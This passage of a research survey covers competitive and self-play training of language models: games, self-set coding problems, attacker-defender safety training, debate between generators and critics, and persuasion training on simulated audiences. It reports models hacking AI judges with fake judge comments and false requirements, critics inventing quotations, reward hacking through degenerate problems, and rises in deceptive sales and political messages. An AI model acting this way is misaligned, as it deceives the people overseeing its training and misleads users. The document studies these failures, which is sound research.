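| A reasoning judge that compared answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |

The model trained on comparisons did much better on hard prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that comparisons caused the difference, because that model's judge was also twice as large. Both judges that the models fooled in testing, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool in this way.

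Some of the tricks were particularly suited to comparisons. The model added false requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met and the rival answer probably didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and favour the answer that contained them. This resembles sabotage in a workplace tournament, because making a rival look worse can be enough to win a comparison. It wouldn't raise the model's score if the judge scored each answer separately.

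## Language models playing games and setting tasks against themselves

Tricks that fool a judge don't work when the rules of a game or the output of a program decide the result. Researchers have therefore trained language models to play simple games against themselves, or to set themselves problems whose answers a computer can check. They hope the resulting skills carry over to ordinary mathematics and science questions.

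### Three games against itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) trained models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn Poker, each player gets one card from a pack of three (jack, queen and king) and can check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources that they value differently, so a trade can make both better off, but the reward is still zero-sum.

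The same model plays both sides, and its instructions specify which side it is on. It writes out its reasoning before each move. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the winning side wrote, including its reasoning, more likely and everything the losing side wrote less likely. The opponent is always the current version of the model, whereas AlphaStar also kept past versions as opponents.

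The two sides of a game don't always have equal chances. By the end of training, the first player was winning 62% of self-play games. In a game with that split and no draws, the first player's average reward is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 and the second player's is −0.24. SPIRAL keeps a running average b for each side of each game and subtracts it from the reward R:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

advantage = R − b

A win then counts for 0.76 when the model moves first and 1.24 when it moves second. Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the updates over many games, but it removes noise, which matters when each update uses only 128 samples.

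Without these separate averages, the model's reasoning shrank from around 3,500 characters to almost nothing within about 200 updates, although the model still played the game. Its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. The reward depended only on the result of the game, so it did not directly encourage the reasoning that the researchers wanted the model to carry over to other tasks.

### What carried over

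With the averages in place, self-play on all three games raised a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on average across eight mathematics and general reasoning tests. Training it to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7%. Self-play also prepared the model better for harder versions of the games. In Kuhn Poker with five cards instead of three, the self-play model won 50% of its games, while the model trained by imitation won 29%.

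Models that had already had more training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model trained on reasoning gained 1.4. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from teaching a base model to reason at length before answering, which other kinds of training also do.

To look for habits that the model had transferred from the games to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the model's reasoning. Explicit calculations of expected value rose from 15% to 78% of the poker games studied, and from 12% to 28% of the mathematics solutions. By the end, working through a problem case by case was about equally common in the games and the solutions. These patterns are consistent with transfer, but they don't prove that the new habits caused the higher scores.

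### Self-play against a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against two fixed opponents, a Mistral model and a Gemini model, to test whether the opponent had to improve too.

| Training on Kuhn Poker | Average of eight tests | MATH500 | AMC 2023 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 73.4% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| Against fixed Mistral | 29.6% | 64.0% | 31.6% | 43.6% |
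| Against fixed Gemini | 33.4% | 69.2% | 29.8% | 55.5% |
| Self-play | 43.4% | 76.4% | 61.2% | 57.7% |

Training against a fixed opponent, whether Gemini or Mistral, did not improve the model's average score. The model trained against Gemini did better on general questions but worse on most of the mathematics tests, while the one trained against Mistral did worse on nearly everything. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model learned to exploit its opponent's fixed strategy rather than to reason more generally.

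A single hand of Kuhn Poker shows how a fixed habit can reward a bad rule. Each player puts in one chip, and a bet costs one more. A first player with the jack, the lowest card, loses one chip by checking. Suppose the player bluffs by betting instead, and the opponent always calls with the king but folds the queen with probability f. The average result is

½ × (−2) + ½ × [f × 1 + (1 − f) × (−2)] = 1.5f − 2

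Bluffing with every jack loses less than one chip on average if the opponent folds the queen more than two thirds of the time. The average loss is 0.65 chips if the opponent folds the queen 90% of the time, and 2 chips if the opponent never folds it. In self-play, the other copy can learn to call, and the bluff is then no longer worthwhile. A fixed opponent that folds often keeps rewarding the bluff, so the learner never has to work out whether a bet makes sense.

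However, the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. The fixed opponents were different models, not frozen copies of the learner, and they may have been too strong. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won only about a fifth of its Kuhn Poker games against a Gemini model, so it would have had few wins to learn from. The experiment also covered just one game and one starting model.

### A reward for setting hard problems

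A model can also compete with itself by setting problems for itself to solve. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model alternates between two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it receives two of the three and has to supply the third, which can be the output, an input that would produce it, or a program that fits several examples.

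The solver's reward is absolute, because the computer checks each answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver. If the solver succeeds in a share s of several attempts, the proposer gets

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The reward for the same problem therefore changes as the solver improves. With eight attempts, it might develop like this:

| Solver's successes | Proposer's reward |
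|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 |

When the solver first solves a problem that had been too hard, the problem starts to earn the proposer reward. That reward fades as the solver masters the problem, so the proposer has to move on to harder ones to keep earning it.

The proposer gets the highest average reward from problems somewhat easier than those the solver can barely solve, because the solver often fails every attempt at the hardest problems, and the proposer then gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward over n attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ, where the second term accounts for the times when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the average is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%.

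Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, confirmed that the problems get harder. They collected 800 output-prediction problems from different stages of an Absolute Zero run and gave them to the same trained model, which solved fewer of the later ones.

The method worked well on small models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4% without any problems written by people. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Chae and colleagues tested whether such a model could solve problems that the original could not. The trained model did better when each model had only a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original caught up and scored slightly higher, although that difference was within the range of chance. Training had mainly made the model more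 likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally.

### Problems that are hard for the wrong reason

A low success rate doesn't show why the solver fails. Suppose a program prints one of four words at random, and whichever word came up is recorded as the correct answer. A solver that guesses evenly among the four will match it 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that gives the proposer the most reward. The solver can't learn to do better, so the proposer's reward never falls.

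Zhao and colleagues excluded such problems with a filter. A program had to run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output when run twice. A proposal that failed earned the proposer −1. A program that flips a coin would pass the repeat test half the time, but with a reward of 0.5 for passing, the proposer would still average ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25.

The filter can't reject a problem that has a definite answer but teaches nothing useful, such as a long chain of arbitrary operations. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that concurrent work by Bailey and colleagues found that problem-setting models learn to exploit their reward by setting degenerate tasks. Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide that scores each problem for relevance, which helps only if the guide's judgments are sound.

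### Filtering the problems or checking the answers

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs and varied two safeguards separately to see which one keeps this kind of training stable. One is the filter that decides which problems enter the training data, and the other is a grounded reward, which depends on the program's real output.

The filter accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, the system accepted anything it could read as a problem. The solver's reward was either grounded or based on agreement. Under the agreement reward, an answer earned the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, which was measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

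The agreement reward is relative, but unlike a move in rock-paper-scissors, an answer earns more simply because it is common. If nine of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one, the wrong answer earns 0.56 and the right one earns 0.19. Training then makes the wrong answer even more common.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language they had designed so that every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the simple-language test.

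| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Real output | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

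The filter prevented collapse with every reward it was tested with, even when neither role's reward used the real output. Without the filter, training in Python collapsed even with a grounded reward. The training data filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so the solver learned little from having its answers checked against one recorded output.

In the simple language, where ambiguous programs are impossible, a grounded solver trained without the filter stayed near its starting accuracy. A grounded reward can be enough to prevent collapse if the environment already rules out bad problems, although it produced little or no improvement here. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than reward design. But their filter works by running the code, so the result doesn't show that a model can train itself without an outside check.

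Their proposer's reward may also have made collapse more likely. In their formula as written, the proposer gets the full reward of 1 for a problem that the solver never solves, whereas in Absolute Zero it gets nothing for such a problem.

When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, training collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used real outputs than if it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer rewarded using real outputs writes cleaner problems, on which the solver's attempts agree sooner. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the filtered runs, where all the problems were clean and the solver kept improving.

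They also let some bad problems through the filter in runs that used the agreement reward and the proposer's own claims. When the filter admitted 5% of the problems it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on output prediction was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of these problems, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. At the 40% rate, the average score on a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

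Even with a strict filter, the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the training data, so the solver was mostly training on old problems.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

In safety training, developers usually collect prompts that make a model misbehave and then train the model to handle them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model as both attacker and defender at once. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look harmful. As the defender, it answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Automatic classifiers decide the result. The attacker wins by getting a harmful answer or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the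 defender can't win by refusing everything.

The researchers tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families on 14 safety benchmarks. Models trained this way were substantially more robust than models trained on a fixed set of attacks. Attacks succeeded up to 95% less often than against the starting models, which had already had ordinary safety training. The attacks generated during training were also 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a frozen defender. That attacker came to rely on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

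### Competition or adjusted difficulty?

In all these methods, the challenge changes as the model learns, so it is hard to tell whether competition itself helps or whether the model just needs problems at the right level. Absolute Zero's proposer reward differs from a purely competitive one only on problems the solver never solves. If the proposer always earned 1 − s, its reward would fall by exactly as much as the solver's success rate rose, and its best strategy would be to set impossible problems. Because it gets no reward for unsolved problems, it does better by setting hard problems that the solver can sometimes solve, much as a teacher would.

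Zhao and colleagues removed parts of Absolute Zero one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 46.8% |
| Proposer not trained | 45.4% |
| Proposer not shown earlier problems | 43.8% |
| No program-writing problems | 43.8% |
| Output prediction only | 43.3% |

Training the proposer added only 1.4 points, so rewarding it for difficulty wasn't the main source of the gains. Showing it earlier problems and asking for something different added 3.0 points, and using all three kinds of problem instead of one added 3.5. Chae and colleagues also found that the exact difficulty target mattered little. When they changed the reward to favour problems the solver gets right half the time, accuracy fell by 2%, although a related system, R-Zero, had used that target successfully. Varying the supply of checkable problems seems to have helped more than precisely adjusting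 their difficulty, at least in these small models.

Competition wasn't necessary for gains as large as SPIRAL's either. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems with an absolute reward for correct answers, and its average on the eight tests reached 46.0%, compared with 44.5% after training on the three games. Training on the games after the mathematics raised the average to 47.9%, so the model may learn something from the games that it doesn't learn from the problems. Self-play also needed no mathematics problems, which is useful where good ones are scarce.

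The comparison with fixed opponents can't answer the question, because the self-play opponent was both still learning and equal in strength to the learner. A better test would use a series of frozen opponents and replace each one when the learner starts to beat it regularly. If that worked as well as self-play, the benefit would come mainly from the difficulty, and the opponent wouldn't need to learn while playing.

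## Debate: rewarding a model for convincing a judge over an opponent

A computer can check a program by running it, but the reward for a research plan or a history essay has to come from a judge, and models can learn to fool judges. Debate training rewards a second model for showing the judge what is wrong with the first model's answer.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game between two copies of a model. Both see the same question and each gives an answer, though the answers may match. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each copy is trained to maximise its chance of winning. After training, users need only the opening answers.

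Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last point in dispute, without knowing everything about both places.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how much debate could expand the range of questions a weak judge can settle. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. The judge can't count them all but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to say how many are below 512. If she gives the true figure, 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half, which has only 75. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half where her count is wrong, and she splits that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about one number, which the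 judge tests. Alice can't win from a false opening claim if Bob plays well, so her best strategy is to tell the truth.

With optimal play and a suitable judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same kind of judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a short, checkable proof. The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters always find the best move, even if that takes an impossible amount of computation.

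For ordinary questions, the proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium. Training also has to reach an equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues warn that debaters who have learned to be honest might forget how to answer lies, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again. The StarCraft agents that trained only against current opponents similarly forgot old defences.

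Irving and colleagues tested the assumption on images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random non-blank pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. It won slightly more often when it moved second (90.4%) than when it moved first (87.4%). Its overall win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit at the start. The players chose their moves by search, so the experiment tested whether honesty wins under strong play, but not whether players would learn to be honest through training.

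### Lies that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none, and split this into the claims that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because the judge could learn to recognise it. But they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions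 they studied.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the argument looks just like an honest one of the same length. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

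They also found that rewarding wins encourages exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater honestly says 98% while the other says 99.99%. The judge will prefer the higher number whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Their solution was to reward accurate probabilities instead of wins. One rule of this kind scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule the honest debater scores higher on average, with −0.098 compared to −0.184 for the exaggerator.

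Later theory tried to remove the need for unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even if its computing time is limited. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which is designed to prevent obfuscation. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses the subclaim whose probability it rates as least accurate, and the process repeats until a subclaim is simple enough to check. The estimator only has to give well-calibrated probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw. The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that small changes in those probabilities don't greatly change the verdict on the whole claim.

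In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol on questions about long stories. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger models checked the final subclaims. For each subclaim, the estimator received a penalty of (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that the subclaim was true, and y is 1 if the subclaim was true and 0 if it was false. The prover received reward for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

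Neither model clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters didn't do noticeably better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator kept guessing close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can achieve. Their evidence is too limited to establish this, because they used small models and shallow debates and didn't test obfuscated arguments. The prover's policy also barely changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a prover would learn if training worked.

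### Debates about a hidden story

Training worked better in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that debater's answer at the end of the debate.

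For comparison, the researchers trained a "consultant", which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while consultancy training made no clear difference. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, whereas the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o as the judge, but this was much less true of consultants. Having an opponent therefore seems to have discouraged tricks that worked on only one judge.

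The benefit didn't come mainly from refutation, however. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was more accurate with a debate than with one consultant mostly because a debate showed the evidence for both answers. Letting the debaters respond to each other added only about two points, and the judge was just as accurate when each side gave one speech and neither could reply. Arnesen and colleagues therefore provide evidence that debate training can help a judge, but not that the judge rejects lies because opponents refute them.

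### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues' August 2026 study, which found that comparing pairs of solutions made the judge easier to hack, was mostly about debate. They again trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen judge, but this time the model both wrote a solution, as the generator, and argued against it, as the critic. The judge decided whether the final answer was correct. It could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and the generator could choose its own answer.

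The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The generator's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, for example, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The generator's reward for the same solution therefore falls as the critic gets better at attacking it.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
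|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads the critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the automatic check. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. With the judge alone, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is safer. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half the training examples taught the model to write solutions.

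The generator trained without a critic learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the absent critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60% of the way through. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the generator still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same pattern of hacking.

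Such tricks may carry over easily to new problems because a model can exploit the same weakness in a judge on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why rewards on training problems and new problems stayed closer together with an AI judge than with automatic checks.

In one experiment, the rewards also overrode the researchers' instruction to give a convincing but wrong answer. The generator followed the instruction at first, then learned to ignore it and reached a similar peak accuracy to a normally instructed generator. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This is reassuring about a bad instruction, but the researchers didn't test models with misaligned behaviour learned in earlier training.

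### Testing for cycles

As in other self-play, a steady win rate can't show whether the generator and the critic are improving, staying the same or cycling through the same strategies. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested saved versions of the generator against critics from slightly earlier and later in training.

If both models are improving, later versions of the generator should do better against a fixed critic, and later versions of the critic should make a fixed generator do worse. By this test, the generator improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither showed a consistent trend. Accuracy on new problems levelled off at about the same time as the generator's progress.

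In a cycle, a later generator might start losing to an old critic that its predecessors had learned to beat. The researchers saw no clear cycling, but they compared versions only up to 5% of the run apart, so they couldn't test directly for a strategy that disappeared and returned much later. The lack of continued improvement over recent opponents is some evidence against a strong cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which a learner would keep beating them. Noise could still hide small or slow cycles.

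### What the critic learns

The critic learned worse habits than the generator. Its instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions and point out only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because agreeing with a correct solution earned it almost no reward. Instructing it instead to present the strongest evidence against every solution led to the same behaviour. The critic pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems.

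In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic started writing much longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues say the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack.

Limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced by a penalty, kept the game balanced. With the longest limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the generator's accuracy held up. However, a subtle mathematical error may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers expect critics to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

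The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations, falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. Letting the generator reply reduced the damage, and accuracy with the weakened judge was then nearly the same as with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn improved the training signal even though the generator used it to shout back.

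Ignorance only partly explains the critic's bluffs. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic may therefore recognise an error but struggle to convince a weaker judge of it.

### A worse judge can still train a better generator

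Wells and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, saw an even clearer split between the two roles. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Qwen's solutions became more accurate during training. With this weak judge, their final accuracy was between that of models trained without a critic and that of models trained on checked answers.

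But the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. A judge as capable as the debaters also started to reject more correct answers, though more slowly.

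Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because training compares the rewards of different solutions to the same problem. A correct solution only needs to win more often than an incorrect one, even if it loses most of the time. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the judge accepts them at the following rates.

| Situation | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Verdicts that are right | Extra reward for being correct |
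|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.50 |
| The critic learns to bluff | 30% | 5% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| The generator learns to bluff | 95% | 90% | 52.5% | 0.05 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct solutions. A correct solution still earns 0.25 more on average than a wrong one, so training favours correctness, but more weakly. In the third row, the judge accepts nearly every solution, so training does little to favour correctness.

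So what the generator learns is partly separate from what the judge comes to believe. Kenton and colleagues plan to deploy only the generator's first answer, so they would accept a critic that lies if this made the generator more accurate. A lying critic would be a bigger problem for someone who relied on the debate itself to make a decision. The two roles in the experiments also shared one set of weights, so habits learned as a critic could in principle affect how the model behaves elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues note that the roles might interfere with each other's learning, but they didn't test for this.

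The two experiments are hard to compare directly. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems at the start, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The training curves that Wells and colleagues published come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, under which it always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. They suggest penalising critiques that the generator can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

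### Does the critic have to learn?

Researchers can study these incentives with less compute by generating many arguments and selecting the winners, without training a model. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a smaller Qwen model as the main judge. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They calculated which solutions would win if the generator submitted the best of n attempts and the critic replied with the best of m critiques.

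If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom of N solutions, its chance of being the best of n random draws is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50, increasing n from 1 to 10 raises the top solution's chance of being selected from 2% to 18%. A larger n therefore puts more pressure on the generator to satisfy the judge, much as more training would.

On one set of programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy even as the win rate rose. Adding a critic mostly fixed this, but giving the critic more attempts made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of task. Letting the generator reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

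In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the generator did about as well with a frozen critic as with no critic, or worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator.

Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Best-of-n selection treats each question separately, so the generator can't learn a trick on one question and use it on others. In longer training, a generator could discover what a frozen critic always misses, as the Go adversary did with a frozen KataGo. Arcadia's debaters also couldn't reason privately before speaking, and its main experiments used only 28 questions. The researchers call their result on critic optimisation inconclusive and suggest that harder problems or stronger pressure on the generator might reveal a benefit.

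### Which judges benefit

A critic can help only if it notices errors that the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, a stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and a weaker one judged them. The study compared this debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. It scored the judge by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

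| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the answer itself: no critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

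The last two columns cover only reviewed cases in which the judge reached the right verdict. Debate helped the first three pairs, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised what it had read.

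Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Later replies did not measurably change the verdicts. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two conditions from general differences in ability, but developers could easily check for both before using debate in training.

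Debate may help human judges where it does not help some AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 human participants and a range of AI judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, and the judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

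People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultation with a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so although it gained 16.3 points, it finished 7.6 points above chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

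Among AI judges without artificially induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The title's claim about weaker AI models is too broad, since at least one of them improved. The larger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had less to teach them than to teach people.

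Carro and colleagues always made one debater defend a falsehood, whereas Irving and colleagues wanted both to be free to argue for the truth. Neither comparison of judges involved training the debaters, so neither shows how a judge would handle a critic trained against it. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the stronger judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start but rejected more of the correct ones as the critic learned.

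## Sales, elections and social media: training on an audience's choice between messages

Shoppers, voters and social-media users often choose between messages without a critic to point out false claims, as a critic can in a debate. If a company trains a language model on those choices, it reinforces whatever persuades people, whether or not it is true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this kind of training and found that it usually increased deceptive or inflammatory messages. The title is their name for competitive success that makes a model less aligned, which here means less truthful and less safe.

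### Two messages and 20 readers

El and Zou trained two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social-media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

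For each training source, the same model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. Each audience member had a short biography. The paper's two example biographies are of film characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The other message was discarded, so the reward was relative. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages, because those thoughts might show which part of a message worked, which a choice alone doesn't. Both methods made a single pass through the data, with no further rounds against stronger rivals.

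### More wins and more flagged messages

After training, El and Zou used the simulated audience again to compare each model's messages with those of its untrained version. They also had GPT-4o check each message using a set of questions they call probes. The table's fourth column gives the share of messages flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (the other tasks), before and after training. The last column gives the same figures for populism (elections) and encouragement of unsafe behaviour (social media).

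| Task | Model and training method | Win rate against untrained model | Misrepresentation or disinformation | Populism or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
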